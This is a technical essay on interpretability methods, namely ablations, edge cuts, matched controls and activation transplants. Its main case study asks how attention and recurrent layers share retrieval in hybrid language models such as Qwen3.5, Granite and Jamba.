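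Attention knockout avoids this error if the code edits the attention scores, because each head has its own scores and the heads are mixed later. The same error can occur with Mamba's output projection. Simple tests can catch many such errors. Khan and colleagues checked that their rewritten attention code reproduced the original model's logits to within 0.00006, and that replacing a layer's activations with identical copies changed nothing. For an edge cut, a researcher can also check that the first affected layer's output changes only at the chosen reading positions.

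The measure can mislead even when the cut is correct. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying prompts right but none of the prompts in a second task, adding two numbers. Accuracy is insensitive near its ceiling, as in some of the experiments described earlier. At zero it can't fall at all, so if Huang had used it to test whether the copying heads matter only for copying, the answer would have been yes regardless of what the heads do. Log-probability can still fall on both tasks. Before any head was removed, the right answer's log-probability averaged −0.83 nats (natural-logarithm units) in copying and −7.44 in addition, which correspond to probabilities of about 44% and 0.06%.

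### Damage that any cut would do

A researcher needs to compare a cut with similar cuts elsewhere to find out whether its effect is larger than general disruption would produce. Huang used half of the copying prompts to select the five heads whose individual removal did the most harm, then measured their effects on the other half. If Huang had used the same prompts for both steps, heads whose removal looked harmful by chance during selection would have looked just as harmful in the test.

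Removing one of the five selected heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 nats on average, equivalent to cutting its probability by about a third. For 1,000 random sets of five heads, the average was 0.029 nats, or about 3%. Four of the five selected heads were in the first two layers, which feed every later layer, so Huang also drew random heads from the same layers as the selected ones. Their average was 0.051 nats. No random set in either comparison had as large an average effect as the selected heads.

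These heads matter for copying, but they may not do anything specific to it. In the first run, with 200 prompts per task, removing them also lowered the log-probability of the right answer on an unrelated task, addition, by about 0.27 nats, or two thirds of the drop on copying. The drop on copying was 0.139 nats larger, and 7.8% of random sets of heads had a difference at least as large (p = 0.078). With 500 prompts per task, the difference fell to 0.056 nats and p rose to 0.274.

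This doesn't prove that the heads are general-purpose. Addition is the only comparison, and it's a poor one. The model almost never gives the answer being measured, so a change in that answer's probability is weak evidence about its ability to add. In DistilGPT2, the selected heads had a much larger effect on copying than on addition (p = 0.001). For GPT-2 small, Huang showed that the selected heads affect copying, but not that their effect is specific to copying.

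The problem extends to larger sets of components. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) searched five language models for circuits, sets of components that account for a particular task, on six tasks including addition and science questions. Removing a task's circuit of heads and MLPs usually did more harm than removing a random set of the same size and make-up, but removing another task's circuit did nearly as much harm. The average difference between the two circuits was 0.7 percentage points with one method of finding circuits and 5.4 with another. The circuits consisted largely of the same MLPs, which apparently matter for nearly everything. Comparing a circuit with a random set doesn't reveal this, because most randomly chosen components aren't important for any task.

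The best control for cutting an edge is another cut that matches it in everything except the information in question. *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models* (2026) comes close. It cuts the edge through which a cultural group's name attends to an item associated with that group and, as a control, the edge through which another group's name attends to the same item. Both cuts remove an edge to the same source token, so a difference between their effects is hard to attribute to that token or to the size of the cut.

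#### Disturbances of the same size

A random head may produce a much smaller output than the head under test, so even a control with the same number of heads can disturb the model less. Kousar and Zia therefore matched the size of the disturbance. They replaced the output of one block at a time with its average in MambaVision, an image classifier that combines Mamba and attention. This adds a vector to the residual stream, equal to the average minus the actual output. For the control, they left the block's output in place and added the same vector with its entries shuffled. The shuffled vector has the same length and enters at the same point, but no longer corresponds to what the block computed.

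In the smallest of the three MambaVision models, one attention block seemed to matter most, since replacing its output lowered accuracy by 1.13 percentage points. However, the shuffled control lowered it by 1.29 points. Averaged over all 12 blocks, the effects of the real and shuffled ablations differed by less than 0.05 points. The test can detect a difference when one exists, since in DeiT-Small, a classifier that uses only attention, some real ablations lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than their controls did.

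A block's content may still matter when the real ablation and the control do equal damage. The ablation removes the content, while the control keeps it and adds noise, so the damage could have different causes. But the match does mean that the size of the damage can't be used as evidence of lost content. MambaVision also loses so little accuracy when any single block is removed that there isn't much to explain. The content evidently does matter when all six attention blocks are removed together. When Kousar and Zia did this, accuracy fell by 20.6 points, compared with 7.8 for shuffled disturbances that kept the blocks' alignment with each other.

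Some places in the network were also far more fragile than others. Disturbances of about the same relative size did roughly 0.6 points of damage at one block and 0.1 at another, whether or not they were shuffled. This matters for the argument by Endy and colleagues that damage confined to certain layers of Mamba is evidence of missing information, because a cut could do the most harm in those layers simply because the model is fragile there. To test this, a researcher could subtract a shuffled version of the vector that an edge cut subtracts and see whether the harm peaks in the same layers.

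### Another set of heads with the same effect

Passing all these tests does not by itself show that the chosen components are where the model performs the computation. Jiang and Zhang examined this inference for what they call the state sink, the unusually large step sizes mentioned earlier at boundary tokens, such as the start of a text or a newline.

They selected the Mamba-2 heads whose step size responds to the start token but not to other kinds of boundary. In the 2.7-billion-parameter model, these "specialists" are 254 heads, about 5% of the total. They then selected the 254 heads with the highest activation. The two sets had only 13 heads in common. The table shows how much removing each set raised the model's loss, in nats, beyond the effect of removing the same number of random heads. The last two columns leave out the shared heads.

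| Model and predicted tokens | Specialists | Most active | Specialists, unshared | Most active, unshared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, first eight tokens of a text | 0.81 | 3.22 | −1.11 | 2.01 |
| 1.3B, newlines | 1.76 | 8.24 | −1.29 | 3.53 |
| 2.7B, first eight tokens of a text | 1.70 | 2.40 | 0.82 | −0.16 |
| 2.7B, newlines | 6.79 | 7.34 | 6.58 | 1.68 |

Removing the second set did at least as much damage as removing the first in every row. A researcher who found only the specialists and showed that removing them does great harm would have been wrong to call them the circuit for boundary tokens.

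However, the sets are less independent than their small overlap suggests. When the shared heads are left out, both sets do more harm than random heads only in the last row, so newline prediction in the larger model is the clearest case of two separate sets that both matter. In the other rows, the effect of one set depends on the 11 to 13 heads it shares with the other.

Jiang and Zhang also found that the result depended on which part of a head they changed. Altering the token-dependent part of Δ in the specialists moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing the same heads' output raised it by 1.5 to 7.3. They had selected the heads by Δ, but the variation in Δ accounts for little of the effect. (Each head still had the default step size that it learned in training, so this doesn't show that Δ as a whole is unimportant.)

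Jiang and Zhang's retrieval test shows how much a conclusion can depend on the control. Each model had to find a fact in a text of 1,024 tokens. Removing the specialists reduced successes from 30 out of 30 to none in both Mamba-2 and the original Mamba, where the specialists are channels instead of heads. Removing a random set of the same size did no harm in either model. Jiang and Zhang then removed other heads or channels with large step-size activations. Mamba-2 still succeeded every time, but the original Mamba failed every time. If they had used only the random control, the specialists would have looked uniquely important in both models.

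If removing either of two sets does damage, both may be necessary. Other studies find several sets that are each sufficient. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports circuits with almost no components in common that can each perform the same task in one language model. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using words of different frequency. The circuits for rare and common words looked different, but connections found with one group of words also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. The differences seem to come largely from the search procedure, which has to choose among interchangeable connections.

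Even a circuit that performs a task perfectly may not have a single explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) trained a tiny network to compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true. Many of its parts could do this alone, and each part had several valid interpretations.

### What a transplant adds

A cut can show that the model needs something from a path, and a transplant can help show what. In the running example, a researcher would record what "by" reads from "Music" in the prompt "YouTube Music is owned by" and insert it into the Beats Music prompt, in the same layers and with everything else unchanged. The two experiments together distinguish cases that a cut alone can't:

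| Answer after the cut | Answer after the transplant | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | "Google" | The edge carries information that tells the two companies apart |
| Wrong | "Apple" | The edge supplies something both prompts share, or other paths outweigh the new content |
| Wrong | Neither | The mismatch disrupts the model, or the edge carries only part of what it needs |
| "Apple" | "Google" | The model uses what the edge delivers, but can get the same information elsewhere |

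The capital-city neurons that Yavuz studied belong in the second row. Yavuz also tested two-step questions, such as one about the villain opposed to the main character of *The Lion King*. The model has to identify Simba before it can answer "Scar". Yavuz selected 12 neurons and gave them the values they have when the question is just who the main character is. The answer usually changed to the intermediate one, here "Simba". It did so for 9 of 11 questions in Qwen3-1.7B, 9 of 11 in Llama-3.2-1B and 8 of 10 in Gemma-3-1B, but never with random neurons.

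Transplants need controls too. When Yavuz took the values from an unrelated two-step question, the gap between the logits for "Scar" and "Simba", or their equivalents, still typically shrank by 85 to 92%. Much of the shift therefore came from disrupting the right answer, and only part of it can have come from information about Simba. The matching transplant provides better evidence because it raised the logit of the intermediate answer by 4.1, as well as lowering that of the right answer by 3.7. Any damage could lower the right answer's logit, but it is less likely to raise the logit of one particular alternative. Setting a separately chosen group of neurons to zero, for example, mainly lowered the right answer's logit.

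What a transplant can show also depends on the prompt that supplies the values. For multiple-choice questions, *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) uses two kinds of alternative prompt, one that changes the letter of the correct option and one that changes its content. If a single prompt changed both, a changed answer wouldn't show whether the transplanted values carried the letter or the content.

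Khan and colleagues used both a cut and a transplant on Laya, the classifier that tends to follow an option's name when it conflicts with the description. The cut showed that each option's marker needs to read the name in layers 14 to 17. They then took the markers' states from a run in which names and descriptions agreed and inserted them into a run in which they conflicted. From layer 16 on, this undid the effect of the conflict, while transplanting the states of the descriptions, the question or the text had no effect. The cut shows where the transfer happens, but the transplant was needed to show that the markers hold its result soon afterwards.

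Like ablation, a transplant can create states that the model never produces on its own. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose a model's states for one kind of input all lie within a circle of radius 1. Taking the first coordinate from the state (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle. Such a state is harmless if later layers ignore the difference, but it might activate a part of the network that ordinary inputs never use. The model would then give the predicted answer for the wrong reason.

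To test how easily this can happen, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, gave four language models hidden pathways that stayed inactive on every ordinary test prompt. They then used a method that learns which direction in a state to swap to change the answer. When the hidden pathways could push individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of the method's successes on a task of choosing "he" or "she" relied mainly on those pathways. A transplanted state's distance from ordinary states poorly predicted whether a success was genuine.

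In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions showed signs of this problem. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% did on a grammar task, but only when Liu and Chen barred the learned method from the directions that normally matter most. Their check can miss cases where every neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unusual, so the true rates could be higher. The risk is probably greatest when a researcher searches for a transplant that produces the desired answer. Swapping what an edge chosen in advance delivers leaves much less room for such a search, but still mixes content from one prompt with a state built from another.

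## Which layers of a hybrid model perform retrieval

Researchers have used removal and transplants to study how hybrid language models look things up in a prompt, and the two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same layers. A hybrid has a few softmax-attention layers among many recurrent ones. A recurrent layer's fixed-size state can't hold every detail of a long prompt, but softmax layers cache keys and values for all the tokens they can attend to, so they can retrieve information from any of them. The table shows the layout of four hybrids.

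| Model | Recurrent layers | Softmax layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 24 | 8 |
| Granite 4.0-H 1B | 36 | 4 |
| RecurrentGemma-2B | 18 | 8 |
| Jamba-Mini-1.6 | 28 | 4 |

Granite's recurrent layers are Mamba-2. Qwen3.5 uses Gated DeltaNet, a different recurrent layer that also has a fixed-size state.

In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) tested retrieval with a simple lookup task. The prompt contains eight pairs, such as "cherry=steel" and "mango=wood", a question about the value of mango, and the start of the answer, "The value of mango is", so the next token should be "wood". The pairs are random, so the model can't have learned the answer in training. To answer correctly, the model needs information at the last position about which key the question is about, and some part of it has to fetch the matching value from the list. Much of the disagreement about hybrids comes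 from treating these two jobs as one.

### Removing attention

Michalak and Abreu (2025) concluded in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on the attention layers. They hid a sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays and asked two RecurrentGemma models and Jamba to retrieve it. When they set the output of every attention head to zero while the models wrote their answers, all three scored 0%. Giving the context and question twice, which can help recurrent models, made no difference.

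However, Jamba still retrieved the sentence almost perfectly with only 5 of the 32 heads in each attention layer, or about 15%. The 15% is approximate because the paper's figures for where Jamba collapses vary between four and six heads. Removing all of Jamba's attention lowered its score on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, by only 6.6 points. The model could evidently still process text, so a general breakdown is a less likely explanation for the 0%.

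In RecurrentGemma-2B, they also zeroed only the attention weights on the hidden sentence, which is close to cutting edges. This lowered the score from 50.3% to 3.7%. (The uncut score is low, probably in part because this model's attention reaches back only 2,048 tokens.) Keeping those weights and zeroing all the others raised the score to 85.7%. So the model needs to read the hidden sentence through attention as it writes the answer, and most of what it reads elsewhere at that stage seems to make the answer less accurate.

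Two later studies also found that the content comes through attention. Lee, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Memory Pathways*, gave Qwen3.5-4B long texts with questions about them. Cutting every attention edge from the question to the text lowered accuracy from 30.2% to 5.1%, while resetting the recurrent state between the text and the question lowered it to 20.2%. Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models*, had Qwen3.5-9B read a small dictionary, then kept either the attention cache or the recurrent state and discarded the other. The model found the right value 94% of the time with only the cache and never with only the state.

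A failed restoration could also produce that zero. Afendulev and colleagues found that common code for hybrid layers silently ignores a restored state if the question arrives as one chunk, so the model answers as if the dictionary had never been in its context. Before recording any results, they checked that the restored state affected the logits. They also combined the attention cache from one context with the recurrent state from another. All three Qwen3.5 models they tested this way always gave the value from the context that supplied the cache. The 4B and 9B models always answered in the language requested by the context that supplied the state, and the 27B model did so about 95% of the time. This swap is stronger evidence than removing either the cache or the state, because both come from ordinary runs.

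None of these experiments tests whether attention can retrieve anything without the recurrent layers. Michalak and Abreu removed only attention. The other two studies limited what the recurrent layers could carry over from the text, but those layers could still process the question. If retrieval needs both kinds of layer, removing attention would still reduce accuracy to zero.

Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, tested both attention and recurrent heads. They converted a Llama model with 512 attention heads into a hybrid by keeping the 20 heads that mattered most for a lookup task and training recurrent heads to replace the other 492. Removing a single head lowered accuracy on the lookup task below 70% for 11 of the 20 attention heads, but for only 5 of the 492 recurrent heads.

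That contrast results partly from the experiment's design, since Bick and colleagues chose the attention heads for their importance to the same task. Removing heads one at a time would also fail to detect a function spread across many recurrent heads. Removing the most important recurrent head reduced accuracy from 99.3% to 1.6%, a larger drop than removing any attention head except three. Shrinking the recurrent state from 64 to 4 dimensions, with all 20 attention heads in place, lowered accuracy to 72.6%. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that retrieval is "not fully separated from the recurrent backbone".

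### Removing recurrent blocks

Removing every recurrent layer, the counterpart to removing all the attention, is uninformative because it leaves the model too damaged to pass any test. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) reports that doing so in Qwen3.5-0.8B raised perplexity from 7.6 to 268,337.

Zeng and colleagues removed smaller pieces from Qwen3.5-9B, which has eight blocks, each with three recurrent layers followed by a softmax layer. To find out where retrieval happens, they kept only the lower layers and connected them directly to the model's output. Accuracy stayed at the level of guessing until they included layer 19 (counting from 0), a softmax layer, and then rose sharply. They then removed one group of three recurrent layers at a time by zeroing everything those layers mix in from the current position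 and other positions, throughout the prompt. They left the MLPs and softmax layers in place.

They also transplanted the same blocks' outputs between two prompts that had the same dictionary but asked about different keys. They copied a block's output from the last position of the first prompt to the last position of the second, and counted how often the model then answered the first prompt's question. The table shows the results for the two blocks that matter most.

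| Block | Accuracy after removal | Layer 19's attention to the right entry after removal | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|---|
| First block (layers 0 to 2) | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Block before layer 19 (layers 16 to 18) | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.99 |

In the intact model, accuracy is 1.00 and layer 19 puts 0.83 of its attention on the right entry. Accuracy after removal makes the first block look essential to retrieval and the block before layer 19 look irrelevant. The transplant suggests instead that the block before layer 19 determines which value the model retrieves and the first block doesn't affect which one it is.

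The first block matters because it puts each token into a form the rest of the network can use. It doesn't need to carry information about the question to the last position. When Zeng and colleagues replaced it with a fixed linear transformation of each token separately, which can't move information between positions, accuracy returned to 1.00. Removing the block's mixing also raised perplexity on ordinary text from 10.6 to 1,059, so the damage goes far beyond retrieval.

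Borobia and colleagues found the same fragility in the smaller Qwen3.5 model. When they removed six layers at random, perplexity was 204,370 in a trial where layer 0 was removed and averaged 350 in the trials where it was kept. An accuracy of 0.01 after removing the first block is therefore poor evidence that the block plays a role in retrieval.

### Why removal missed the second block

Zeng and colleagues call the block before layer 19 the address block, because it carries the signal for which entry the softmax layers should look up. Removing this block left layer 19 with almost no attention on the right entry, yet the model still answered correctly every time because softmax layers 23 and 27 recovered the answer. According to Zeng and colleagues, the recurrent blocks after layer 19 also carry a weaker signal of which key the question is about, and these later softmax layers can use it.

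Removal and a transplant can then give different results. Suppose the address block contributes 5 units of evidence for "mango", and later blocks contribute 1. Removing the address block leaves 1 unit for "mango" and none for any other key, so a later layer still retrieves "wood". Transplanting the block's output from a prompt about "cherry" leaves 5 units for "cherry" against 1 for "mango", so the model answers "steel".

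Two further measurements support this account. If the model stops after layer 19, so that later layers can't compensate, removing the address block reduces accuracy from 0.75 to 0.35. In the full model, removing it reduces the gap between the logits of the right value and an alternative from 23.8 to 11.6. A gap of 11.6 still makes the right value about 100,000 times as likely as the alternative, so it isn't surprising that accuracy doesn't change. Removing the address block and the later recurrent blocks together, with a control of the same size, would test the compensation more directly.

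The address block's output could influence layer 19 by changing the query at the last position or the keys of the dictionary entries. To find out which, Zeng and colleagues recomputed layer 19's attention with only the query, or only the keys, taken from a run without the address block. The layer picked the right entry on only about half of the prompts with the altered query but on all of them with the altered keys, so the address block shapes the query.

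They then tested where the block gets its information. Just before the final token, they copied the block's recurrent state from one prompt to the other, then let the model process the receiving prompt's own final token. This redirected 99% of answers, while replacing the vector that enters the block at the last position redirected none. So the recurrent state carries the key's identity to the last position, an example of recurrent layers moving information that retrieval needs between positions.

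The two interventions also lead to different conclusions about how the mechanism changes with model size. The table covers six Qwen3.5 models, and its scores appear to be averages over three prompt formats. (This is why the 9B model scores 0.92 after removal here and 1.00 in the table above.) The two largest models have several address blocks, which Zeng and colleagues removed or transplanted together.

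| Model | Accuracy without the address blocks | Answers redirected by transplant |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8B | 0.06 | 0.99 |
| 2B | 0.41 | 1.00 |
| 4B | 0.94 | 0.70 |
| 9B | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| 27B | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 35B-A3B | 0.34 | 0.75 |

The transplants show that both the 0.8B and 27B models use recurrent layers to direct retrieval, and that the 27B model has a backup. Removing blocks alone might suggest that only the 0.8B model uses recurrent layers this way. The 35B model, which activates only part of its network for each token, needs its address blocks as the 0.8B model does, so size isn't the only factor.

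Transplants can also fail to reveal a block's role. Granite 4.0 7B retrieves the answer at two softmax layers, each with its own address block. Transplanting only the first block moved the first softmax layer's attention to the other entry but changed at most 6% of the answers, because the second softmax layer still retrieved by the original key. Transplanting both blocks changed 90 to 100% of the answers. In Qwen3.5-9B, transplanting any one of the address block's three layers redirected no answers, but transplanting all three redirected nearly all of them.

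The strongest evidence that the address block's computation matters comes from moving the block between models. Zeng and colleagues replaced both of Granite 7B's address blocks with the one from Qwen3.5-9B, using fitted linear maps to translate between the two models' vectors. Accuracy was 0.94, compared with 0.00 when they removed the blocks without replacing them. Because the fitted maps might account for some of that accuracy, they also inserted the Qwen block with its recurrent mixing switched off, and accuracy was only 0.18. The reverse swap worked less well. With Granite's blocks in place of its own, and its layers after 19 removed, Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.46, not much better than the 0.35 it scored with no replacement.

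### Where "exclusively" goes too far

Both sides agree that softmax attention does most of the fetching. In Zeng and colleagues' experiments, retrieval first appears at a softmax layer, and the recurrent block before it only supplies the query. This is compatible with every result that Michalak and Abreu report. Their experiments show that attention is necessary for retrieval, and that a small share of the heads can be enough if the recurrent layers are working normally. The word "exclusively" also implies that the recurrent layers contribute nothing, which Michalak and Abreu could have tested only by intervening on those layers.

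The claim is closer to the truth if retrieval means only the step that fetches the value, but it still fails for some hybrids. In *The Key Handoff*, Kale, Baser and Vishwanath (2026) used stories such as one in which the ball belongs to Alice and Alice is in the garden. To say where the ball is, a model has to work out that it needs Alice's location and then look that up. Using transplants, they found that recurrent layers carry the key, here "Alice", to an attention layer that turns it into an answer. In Nemotron-H, attention accounted for 95% of that last step on one version of the task, although only 4 of the model's 28 token-mixing layers are attention layers.

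But a few recurrent layers come after the last attention layer, and Kale and colleagues tested whether these can look up the location themselves. They replaced the layers' state with the state from another prompt, which contained a question about someone else's belongings. In one version of that prompt, Alice was in the garden and Bob in the kitchen, and in the other they had swapped places. Nothing else in the run changed, so any difference in the results had to come from what the recurrent state stored about Alice and Bob.

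In four of the seven hybrids, the swap moved the answer towards Alice's new location, multiplying the odds of "kitchen" over "garden" by 1.3 to 2.7. The effect was largest in Nemotron-H, where it appeared in all 200 stories. Swapping two locations that the question didn't depend on multiplied the odds by only 1.06 in that model, so the layers were retrieving Alice's location in particular.

This second route is weak. In ordinary runs, it changed the odds but not the model's top answer, because attention had already put the right location far ahead. Three hybrids showed no sign of it, and neither did Nemotron-H when the answers were numbers instead of places. An effect this small wouldn't show up in an experiment that only counts correct answers. It therefore doesn't conflict with the results of Afendulev and colleagues, who tested other models and found no correct answers with only the recurrent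 state.

Recurrent layers may also matter more for questions that require more than looking up an answer. When Lee and colleagues reset the recurrent state, Qwen3.5 kept 63% of its accuracy on questions whose answer appears word for word in the text, but only 46% on the others. Attention therefore appears to depend least on the recurrent layers in tests that hide one sentence or list random pairs.

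### What cutting single edges would add

Nearly all the interventions on recurrent layers in these studies act on a whole layer, block or state. Removing the address block cuts every edge in three layers, for every position in the prompt. Transplanting the block's output at the last position replaces everything that position receives from the block. The key, "mango", appears in the dictionary, in the question and at the start of the answer, and neither intervention shows which token supplied it.

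Cutting edges in the address block from the last position to each of these three places in turn could tell them apart. The method described for Mamba, which runs the recurrence a second time without the source's contribution, should also work for Gated DeltaNet, because its output is still a weighted sum of what earlier tokens wrote if the token-dependent factors stay fixed. In Granite's Mamba-2 layers, the short convolution would complicate the test, because it could carry information to the last position from the last "mango", which is only about two tokens from the end of the prompt. Adding a few words after "mango" would help.

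The softmax layers need a separate cut, which removes the edges from the last position to the entry "mango=wood". If Zeng and colleagues are right about compensation, making this cut only in layer 19 should leave most of Qwen3.5-9B's answers intact, while making it in all of layers 19, 23 and 27 should do much more damage. Cutting the edges to a different entry in the same three layers would be a well-matched control. The cut should also cover the comma or line break after the entry. Bick and colleagues describe attention heads that collect a key and its value at the separator after the pair, where other heads then read them. A cut that covered only "mango" and "wood" could therefore miss the position that layer 19 uses.
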